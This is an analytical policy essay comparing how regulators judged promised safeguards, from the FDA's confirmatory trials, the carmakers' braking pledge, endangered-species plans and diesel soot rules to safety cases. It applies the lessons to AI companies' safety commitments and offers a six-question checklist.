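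Nobody has yet isolated the law's effect. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* gives a median time to full approval of 45.9 months for 1992–2014 and 33.6 months for 2015–2025. Part of that fall may arise because the figures include recent drugs only if they passed quickly. A drug approved in 2023 that will take six years is not yet counted. In September 2026, Hilzenrath reported in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that many studies the FDA allows companies to do after approval were behind schedule or overdue, though his investigation also covered medical devices.

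Companies can also avoid promising a confirmatory trial by seeking regular approval, which does not carry the accelerated pathway's requirement to run one. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study of 385 adult cancer drug approvals from 2006 to 2025. Most were regular approvals that extended an existing drug to a new use on surrogate evidence. The pattern covers two decades, so the 2022 law did not create it. But a stricter rule for accelerated approval will achieve less if the FDA grants regular approval on similar evidence.

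### Twenty carmakers and one deadline

Automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras or lasers to detect an imminent crash. It warns the driver and brakes if the driver does not react enough. Ten carmakers pledged in September 2015 to make it standard, and ten more joined in March 2016. Together, the twenty sold more than 99 per cent of new cars in America. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, brokered the pledge with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body.

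The pledge required at least 95 per cent of a company's cars and light trucks, up to 8,500 pounds, to have the system in the production year beginning on 1 September 2022. In track tests at 12 and 25 mph, the brakes had to cut the car's speed by at least 10 mph in one test or by 5 mph in both. The collision warning had to meet two of three federal requirements on its timing.

The companies reported their figures every year, and NHTSA published the first count, which covered vehicles built in the year to August 2017. The table shows the percentage of vehicles with the system at each of five carmakers, using that count and later ones from IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) and *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023).

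| Carmaker | 2017 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | 56 | 92 | 97 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Ford | 2 | 65 | 91 | 98 | 98 |
| General Motors | 20 | 29 | 47 | 73 | 98 |
| Fiat Chrysler, later Stellantis | 6 | 10 | 14 | 96 | 96 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 99 |
| Carmakers, out of 20, that had reached 95% in that year or an earlier one | 2 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 20 |

All 20 met the target. The pledge set no milestones, and several companies left most of the work until late. Stellantis was at 43 per cent in 2021, a year before it complied, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche all rose by more than 20 percentage points in the final year. This rush suggests the deadline mattered, since customer demand alone would probably have produced a steadier rise.

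Carmakers had until the production year beginning in September 2025 to fit automatic brakes to heavier vehicles, those between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds, but a company could meet this target by averaging over its whole production. By 2023 General Motors had automatic brakes on 95 per cent of all the vehicles it produced, but on only 6 per cent of the heavier ones.

IIHS research found that cars with both the warning and automatic braking had half as many rear-end crashes as cars with neither, and that the warning alone cut these crashes by nearly a third. The institute expected the pledge to prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025, but this was a forecast based on the earlier research, not a count of crashes avoided. IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target* reported that many cars had better automatic braking than the pledge required,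 so a system that only just passed the test might prevent fewer crashes.

### A low standard and a late rule

One of the critics' two main complaints is that the pledge required too little. A car could pass by slowing from 25 to 15 mph before hitting the vehicle in front, which would leave it with 36 per cent of its original energy at impact. The pledge did not require pedestrian detection or tests at highway speed. Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation that helped monitor the pledge, asked for both as early as the first count.

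Carmakers often went further than they had promised. By 2023, according to Consumer Reports, the automatic braking systems on new cars typically detected pedestrians. IIHS had made pedestrian detection a condition of its safety awards, and Consumer Reports gave extra points for it, so companies had a commercial reason to exceed the pledge.

The other complaint is that the pledge delayed a binding rule. NHTSA did not propose one until May 2023, after Congress had ordered it to in 2021, and issued it in 2024. The suspicion is reasonable, because Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary programmes weakened support for stricter rules when nearly every firm in an industry had joined, and nearly every carmaker had joined this one. But NHTSA is also slow when there is no pledge. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that, of the 22 rules Congress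 ordered between 2012 and 2015, the agency had completed six by 2022, all late. A braking rule begun in 2016 might well have taken effect after the pledge's deadline. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that cooperation had made the brakes standard "years before there was a legal mandate".

The rule is much more demanding than the pledge. Systems must work at up to 90 mph and avoid hitting vehicles and pedestrians in a series of tests at increasing speeds. Large carmakers were supposed to comply by September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving that date to September 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Jonathan Morrison, who runs the agency, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light.

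Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, called the delay unnecessary in the coalition's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). She found it odd that the government was speeding up the approval of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking, while allowing more time for ordinary cars. The original timetable had already allowed more than five years.

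NHTSA's reason is at least specific, and brakes that activate without cause can also injure people. But the agency is also asking for comments on whether core parts of the rule are practicable, so the requirement could end up weaker as well as later. The Pentagon removed its cluster munitions deadline with a memo, whereas NHTSA has to publish its evidence and take public comments before it can delay the braking deadline.

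### What the two programmes could check and enforce

| | Confirmatory trials | Automatic braking pledge |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as delivery | A completed trial that satisfies the FDA | 95% of vehicles with a system that passes the test |
| Who checks it | The FDA | Carmakers vouch for their own systems |
| What the public can see | A federal database of promised studies | A yearly percentage for each company |
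| Penalty for failure | The FDA can refuse or withdraw approval | None in law |

Carmakers kept their pledge to fit automatic brakes better than drug companies kept their commitments to run confirmatory trials, even though the pledge was more weakly enforced. Incentives probably explain most of the difference. Fitting the brakes cost money but did not put a car model at risk. A confirmatory trial can end a drug's sales, so a company that doubts its drug gains from every year of delay. From 2018 to 2021, Medicare and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials.

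The FDA's powers also helped only if the agency was willing to use them. The inspector general later examined 24 accelerated approvals and found concerns with three, all of which the FDA had granted despite doubts among its own reviewers or outside advisers. Two of those drugs are now off the market, and the third drug's trial is late, according to HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*.

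Carmakers' promise was simpler to keep because automatic brakes already existed when they made it. The companies only had to install them in more vehicles, and Tesla had them on nearly all its 2017 cars. The binding rule, however, requires performance that current systems do not reliably achieve, and its deadline is already slipping.

### How far the rates apply to AI

Neither programme yields a failure rate that anyone could apply directly to AI safeguards. Twenty successes out of 20 sounds conclusive, but even if the carmakers had acted independently, that result would be consistent with a true failure rate as high as 14 per cent:

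0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

They did not act independently, because they shared a deadline and appeared in the same published table. Promises that someone decided to count are also probably kept more often than promises in general, since they have to be clear enough to count and the people who made them know that others are watching.

AI companies make both kinds of promise. Publishing a safety framework is like fitting the brakes, because a company knows how to do it and the result is easy to see. But METR's survey found that only 12 of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published one by December 2025. The sample is small, and the survey measures publication rather than safety, but it covers the right industry and counts the companies that kept their word as well as those that didn't. It suggests that the carmakers' perfect record is too optimistic a guide to even the easiest AI promises.

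A promise to prove that a powerful model is safe before releasing it is closer to a confirmatory trial, since the result is uncertain and a bad one would reduce the company's sales. Here too, the drug figures probably overstate how often such promises will be kept. The FDA decides whether a drug may be sold, while California's law on frontier AI relies on fines and does not require approval before release. A drug also stays the same while researchers study it, whereas OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra that November. At that pace, a trial lasting 2.8 years, the median for cancer drugs whose trials started early, would end after the company had replaced the model several times.

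## How regulators can tell an engineering commitment from an aspiration

Twenty carmakers kept their pledge to fit automatic brakes, but the Pentagon dropped its limit on duds. An official judging either promise when it was made could not have known how it would end. Some officials and judges who have faced this problem have written down how they decide. Two of their tests come from American wildlife law, and others from air pollution law, weapons buying and safety engineering.

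### Conservation plans that nobody has carried out yet

When the US government lists a species as endangered, people who want to build, drill or farm in its habitat can face new restrictions. States, companies and landowners therefore often promise to protect a declining animal themselves, hoping to make a listing unnecessary. Their plan is the promised safeguard, which can be used to justify a decision not to list the species.

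The two federal wildlife agencies published a policy in the Federal Register (2003) for judging conservation plans that have not yet been carried out or are too new to have shown results. Officials judge separately whether people will carry out the plan and whether doing so will help the animal.

| Will people carry out the plan? | Will it work? |
|---|---|
| The plan identifies the parties, staff, funding and other resources | It describes the threats and how the work reduces them |
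| It describes the parties' legal authority and their commitment to proceed | It states interim objectives, with dates |
| Legal procedures, such as environmental review, do not rule out a commitment | It sets out the necessary steps in detail |
| The parties are highly certain to get permits and landowners' permission | It has measurable, scientifically valid standards of progress |
| They are highly certain to attract enough volunteers | It provides for monitoring and reporting |
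| The necessary laws and regulations are in place | It allows the parties to adjust the work as they learn |
| The parties are highly certain to get the money | |
| There is a schedule with interim completion dates | |
| All the parties have approved the plan | |

Regulators can reach different answers on whether a plan will be carried out and whether it will work. A state may have the money and legal power to fence off streams, but the fences won't help if those streams were not the problem. Another plan may be sound but depend on landowners who have not agreed to it.

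Officials count only the parts of a plan that are certain enough on both grounds, and they cannot delay a listing decision while a plan's backers finish writing it. If they rely on a plan, they track its progress. They reconsider the listing if the parties miss the schedule or objectives or fail to respond to a worsening threat, or if new information suggests that the animal's status has changed.

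All this takes work. The agencies estimated that writing an agreement takes 2,500 hours on average, more than a year for one person.

Meeting the criteria does not guarantee the result. In 2012 the Fish and Wildlife Service relied partly on conservation agreements in Texas and New Mexico when it decided not to list the dunes sagebrush lizard, which lives among oil fields. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2016, but the service listed the lizard as endangered in 2024, after oil companies had gone twelve years without the restrictions of a listing. The policy allows for such reversals because new threats can appear even when everyone keeps their word.

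### Salmon and the demand for binding plans

The Endangered Species Act puts a stricter duty on federal agencies, which must "insure" that their own projects are not likely to jeopardise a listed species. The government runs 14 sets of hydroelectric dams in the Columbia River system, in the north-west, and the dams kill many salmon. Officials argued that the dams could keep operating because future improvements would make up for the harm, but judges rejected three successive plans at least partly because those improvements were too uncertain.

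A judge struck down the first plan in May 2003. He recalled in a later *Opinion and Order* of the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon that some of the plan's measures had not been "reasonably certain to occur".

The second plan reached the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, in *Nat'l Wildlife Federation v. State of Idaho* (2008). The judges considered a promise to install removable weirs and other structures that help young fish pass the dams safely. Officials said they were committed to installing the equipment at every dam "where feasible" and had recently done so at three. The judges did not doubt the officials' good faith, but they held that even a "sincere general commitment" could not offset certain and immediate harm without "specific and binding plans". They found no definite commitment of resources. They added that if the agencies lacked the power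 to guarantee the improvements, the agencies should leave them out of the analysis.

The judges also objected to the timing. Officials expected significant damage to the salmon's habitat for about five years, followed by improvements. Salmon have short lives, so a population could collapse before the improvements arrived. Even a firm promise about the later years does not protect the salmon until then.

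In 2011, in *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service*, the district court faulted the third plan because officials had not identified any specific measures for the years after 2018.

The wildlife agencies loosened the requirement in 2019. Under their new rule, promised mitigation did not "require any additional demonstration of binding plans", according to Bracewell (2026), a law firm. They wanted to treat an agency's commitment to mitigation like its commitment to the rest of a project. An agency has less incentive to carry out mitigation, which is a cost, than to build a dam it wants, though the rule has some logic, since nobody demands extra proof that the agency will build the dam. Alaska's oil companies had similar incentives, and they finished their pipeline but mostly did without double bottoms on the tankers.

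A federal judge in California struck down the 2019 provision on 30 March 2026, ruling that it contradicted the Act's text, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Center for Biological Diversity v. U.S. Department of the Interior*. The Center for Biological Diversity, one of the groups that sued, had objected to counting "even the emptiest of promises".

The same ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), made it easier to count predicted harm. It rejected a rule that officials could consider only effects "reasonably certain to occur". The Act concerns what is likely, which courts have read as more likely than not. A harm with a 60 per cent chance of happening therefore counts, while a promised protection with the same chance may not. The Act treats them differently because it uses the word "insure",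 by which Congress meant uncertainty to count against the project rather than the animal.

The older, stricter rule on mitigation applies again for now. But the agencies have proposed to restore the provisions the judge struck down, and Ibrahim (2026) reported in *Endangered Species Act Evolving* that the agencies expected to finish by the end of the year.

### A diesel filter that lasted 12,800 miles

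American courts have given regulators more leeway when they rely on future technology to tighten a rule. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited the soot from diesel cars to 0.20 grams per mile, starting with the 1985 models. Most of the reduction would have to come from a trap-oxidizer, a device that catches soot in a filter and periodically burns it off.

No trap-oxidizer was good enough yet. The filter had to last 50,000 miles, and the best one reported to the EPA had survived 12,800, in a test car that avoided hills, hard acceleration and speeds above 45 mph. General Motors sued, calling the standard premature, and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued because it thought the standard too weak.

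The appeals court in Washington upheld the standard in 1981, in *NRDC v. EPA*. The opinion, published by the legal website Justia, sets out what an agency has to do when it predicts that a technology will be ready:

1. Answer any theoretical objections to the method.
2. Identify the major steps that remain.
3. Give plausible reasons for believing that industry can complete each step in the time available.

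The EPA had named three remaining problems: finding a durable and efficient filter material, choosing a way to burn the soot, and starting the burning automatically. General Motors largely agreed with the list. It had also called trap-oxidizers the most promising kind of soot trap and acknowledged that production for 1985 was possible. The EPA allowed two to two and a half years to finish the design and about the same amount of time to prepare for production. It could point to rapid progress over the previous 18 months, and it argued that the remaining problems needed money and engineering, not a scientific breakthrough.

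The judges gave the EPA this much latitude partly because it still had time to change course. In a 1973 case, the same court had examined the agency's reasoning much more sceptically. Carmakers were then close to production, and relaxing the standard late would have punished companies that had already invested in meeting it.

The forecast was too optimistic, and the EPA later postponed the standard by two years, to the 1987 models. A reasonable forecast can therefore pass the test and still be wrong. The test may be enough for a pollution limit, because if the filter was late, diesel cars would be no dirtier than they would have been without the rule. But when a promised safeguard is used to permit something, the danger begins at once, and the public bears it if the forecast is wrong.

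### Readiness before a weapon goes into development

The nine-level technology readiness scale measures how far engineers have got, regardless of what they plan to do next. The ethical governor reached about level 3. At level 6, engineers have demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment, and at level 7, they have demonstrated one in an operational environment.

Since 2006, American law has required a senior official to certify that a major weapon's technology has worked in a relevant environment before the weapon enters full development. This corresponds roughly to technology readiness level 6. The official can waive the requirement for national security reasons. GAO, the congressional auditor, has long recommended level 7.

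In its yearly reviews of weapons programmes in the mid-2000s, GAO found that the percentage growth in development costs was several times as high in programmes that began with immature technology as in those that began with mature technology. Immature technology probably does not explain the whole difference, because the most ambitious programmes tend to use the newest technology and might have gone over budget anyway.

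A readiness level is reliable only if the test conditions match those in which the technology will be used. The Army tested its artillery submunitions on a range at mild temperatures, and soldiers later fired them into sand and mud. The scale also measures the state of a technology, not whether anyone is willing to pay for it, so double bottoms for tankers would have rated a 9, the highest level, in 1972.

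### Safety cases

In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, companies often have to argue that a system is safe before they can use it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The method spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question whether following design rules was enough.

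A safety case has four parts. The objectives define "safe enough", and the arguments explain why the system meets them. The evidence supports the arguments, and the scope specifies the conditions in which they hold. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an AI model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm, even if it tries. The evidence includes tests of dangerous abilities and reports from outside testers. The case allows for a year of expected improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software. If progress uses up that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

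It would take about 30 million years of operation without a disaster to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the risk meets that objective, by the same arithmetic that applies to self-driving cars. The safety case therefore depends almost entirely on the quality of its argument.

Critics say safety cases can create a false sense of assurance because good ones are very hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that there was little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners considered them effective. They also wrote that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of future AI systems with much more dangerous abilities.

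A developer has to list the protections that are in place when the system goes into use, so a safeguard due in two years cannot justify releasing a model today. The developer also has to explain why following its own safety framework makes the system safe enough, which is a stricter test than checking whether it followed the framework.

### A short checklist

Six questions cover most of what these tests have in common.

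| Question | Main source |
|---|---|
| Does the promise include a measurable result and a deadline, with earlier dates along the way? | The 2003 wildlife policy |
| Has a working version succeeded in realistic conditions? | Readiness levels |
| Has the promiser named the remaining steps and given a plausible reason why each can be completed in time? | *NRDC v. EPA* |
| Has someone committed the money, staff and legal authority? | The wildlife policy and the salmon rulings |
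| Will someone independent check the result? | Safety cases |
| If the promiser fails, will something happen that it cannot cancel by itself? | The salmon rulings |

The top three questions concern whether the safeguard can be built and will work, and the bottom three concern whether whoever promised it will follow through. A cautious regulator would want good answers to both sets, and would still need to ask what protects people until the safeguard is built. Even if Uber had an excellent plan for its software in 2018, Elaine Herzberg's safety would still have depended on a driver who was looking at a phone.

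### Four promises judged on the day

The table applies the checklist to four promises, using what an official could have known when each was made.

| | Dud-rate policy, 2008 | Ethical governor, 2009 | Braking pledge, 2016 | Facebook's forecast, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result and dates | A figure and a deadline, but no interim dates | A detailed design, but no date | A figure, a test and a deadline, but no interim dates | A rough date, but no measure |
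| Working version | Partly: the Air Force had a compliant bomb, but the Army had missed 1% | Only in a simulator | Yes, already on sale | Partly: for terrorist content, but not for hate speech |
| Remaining steps | Not named | Target identification assumed, not solved | Fit existing systems to more models | Not named |
| Resources | No money assigned | A research grant | No published budget | More reviewers, but nothing specified for the software |
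| Independent check | No, each armed service would check itself | No | No, carmakers would vouch for their own systems | No |
| Consequence | Forces would have to stop using the weapons, but the Pentagon could cancel the rule | None | None in law | None |

A regulator using the checklist would rightly have treated the dud-rate policy as an aspiration, even though it had a deadline and looked close to an engineering commitment. In June 2008 officials already knew that the Army had failed to achieve a 1 per cent dud rate with its guided rocket. They had not explained what would be different this time or assigned any money to the work. The Pentagon removed the deadline nine years later.

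The governor is an easy case. It fails nearly every question, and Ronald Arkin himself described it as far from ready.

Facebook's forecast also fails the checklist, yet Mark Zuckerberg's modest prediction has very probably come true. The checklist is wrong about the technology here because much of the progress came from large language models, which a list of remaining steps drawn up at Facebook in early 2018 would probably not have included. A test that rewards named steps will undervalue promises that depend on a breakthrough. The checklist would still have been a useful guide for Congress, because Facebook had not committed to using better tools once it had them.

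The checklist is most clearly wrong about the braking pledge. The pledge does well on the top half and badly on the bottom half, so a strict regulator would have refused to rely on it, yet all 20 companies kept it. The checklist leaves out motive, which the wildlife policy covers by having officials ask whether the incentives on offer will attract enough volunteers. The lack of a penalty matters less when a safeguard already exists and its maker loses little by supplying it, as an official could have seen was true of the brakes in 2016.

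A regulator can also make the opposite mistake. The Department of Energy's contracts to collect nuclear waste would have scored well on the bottom half, but nobody had built a repository. Consequences also have to fall on the people who can prevent the failure, and the department did not have to pay the damages itself.

Four cases cannot show how accurate the checklist is, especially since the outcomes were known before anyone applied it. In a fairer test, several people would independently score many new promises, then wait to see which were kept. This would also show whether the scorers agree, which is doubtful for a question as open as whether a reason is plausible.

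### Whether strict tests would block better technology

Some of the most successful environmental rules have required technology that did not exist when regulators wrote them. Lawyers call these technology-forcing rules. If the EPA could not have acted until a filter lasted 50,000 miles, carmakers would have had much less reason to develop one. The judges in *NRDC v. EPA* wrote that if they demanded the certainty appropriate to existing devices, the agency could never set a limit until the technology was available. Congress's 1977 provision on soot, quoted in a later ruling on Justia, looks beyond existing devices and refers to technology that the EPA determines "will be available".

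The objection holds for rules that demand a safeguard, but not for decisions that rely on one. Under a technology-forcing rule, a company that fails to develop the device has to stop selling the product, pay a penalty or ask for more time. When a regulator permits something because a safeguard is coming, the company can start selling immediately, and other people bear the risk if the device is late. So it makes sense to accept an uncertain forecast when setting a technology-forcing rule, but to demand much stronger evidence before granting permission. A prediction about the filter could justify a tighter limit for 1985 without justifying dirtier cars in 1981.

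Technology-forcing rules also work better when regulators apply some of the checklist to themselves. When the EPA ordered cuts of 90 per cent in soot and 95 per cent in nitrogen oxides from new heavy-duty engines, it also required a 97 per cent cut in the sulphur in diesel fuel so that the engines could meet the limits, according to the rule on GovInfo, the government's publishing site. The engine makers could not have supplied that fuel by themselves. The agency has also gone back to check its forecasts, and in *Control of Emissions of Air Pollution from 2004 and Later Model Year*, which covers heavy-duty engines, it reaffirmed that a standard it had set in 1997 was feasible.

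Regulators can also be too pessimistic. The EPA concluded that manufacturers could apply advanced technology to no more than 70 per cent of new snowmobiles by 2012, and based its limits on that figure. The D.C. Circuit (2004) sent the standards back and told the agency to clarify its evidence for the figure. Requiring regulators to explain their forecasts therefore does not always favour industry.

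A technology-forcing rule can also become a promise the government fails to keep. On 14 May 2026 the EPA (2026) proposed a two-year delay to emission standards for cars and other light and medium vehicles, calling the standards unattainable. The Environmental Defense Fund (2026), an American campaign group, replied that this "delay" would in practice eliminate the standards for the 2027 and 2028 models. As with the delay to the braking rule, the agency must at least publish its reasons and invite comments.

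The objection is harder to answer when engineers can finish a safeguard only by using the risky product. Self-driving software may be an example, since companies improve it by testing on real roads. A regulator can then give permission in stages, starting with a few vehicles and an interim safeguard that has been shown to work. Arizona could have allowed Uber's tests on condition that the company kept the second operator and the car's factory-installed automatic emergency braking.

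### Promises written to pass the test

Once a checklist is public, companies can write promises to fit it. The wildlife agencies expected this, writing that their criteria could be "construed as requirements" by anyone hoping to avoid a listing. They also partly wanted it, because they thought publishing the criteria would help people write better plans.

All six of the agencies' criteria for whether a plan will work concern what the document contains, such as objectives, detailed steps and provisions for monitoring. A skilled consultant could write a plan that met all six but would do little for the animal, although officials would still have to decide whether they believed it. The oil spill plans that Lee Clarke studied were also detailed.

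Other evidence is harder to fake because it costs the company money or takes control away from it. Money in a fund that someone else controls is stronger evidence than a written budget, because the company cannot easily take it back. A test that outsiders design and run in realistic conditions is also hard to fake. Only a count of duds in Lebanon showed how far the M85 bomblet fell short of its maker's claims. A regulator who expects companies to adapt to the checklist should give most weight to working versions, committed resources and independent checks, and least to the wording of the promise.

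Companies may also respond by promising less. Anthropic did something like this when it wrote a separate, weaker framework to satisfy California's law and kept its stronger promises voluntary. A narrower promise can still help a regulator. If a company will not attach a date or a penalty to a safeguard it has described as certain, the regulator learns how confident the company really is and can decide without counting on the safeguard.

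The most direct protection against a well-written promise is to make the permission expire when the safeguard is due. The company must then present a working device or argue publicly for an extension. This works only if the regulator is willing to let the permission lapse, which becomes harder once people depend on what it allowed. Judges faced this problem in 1979 with the Vermont Yankee and Prairie Island nuclear plants. They questioned the government's confidence in a nuclear waste repository but left the plants' permits in force. An expiry date is therefore most credible early, while the fleet is small or the plant is unbuilt.
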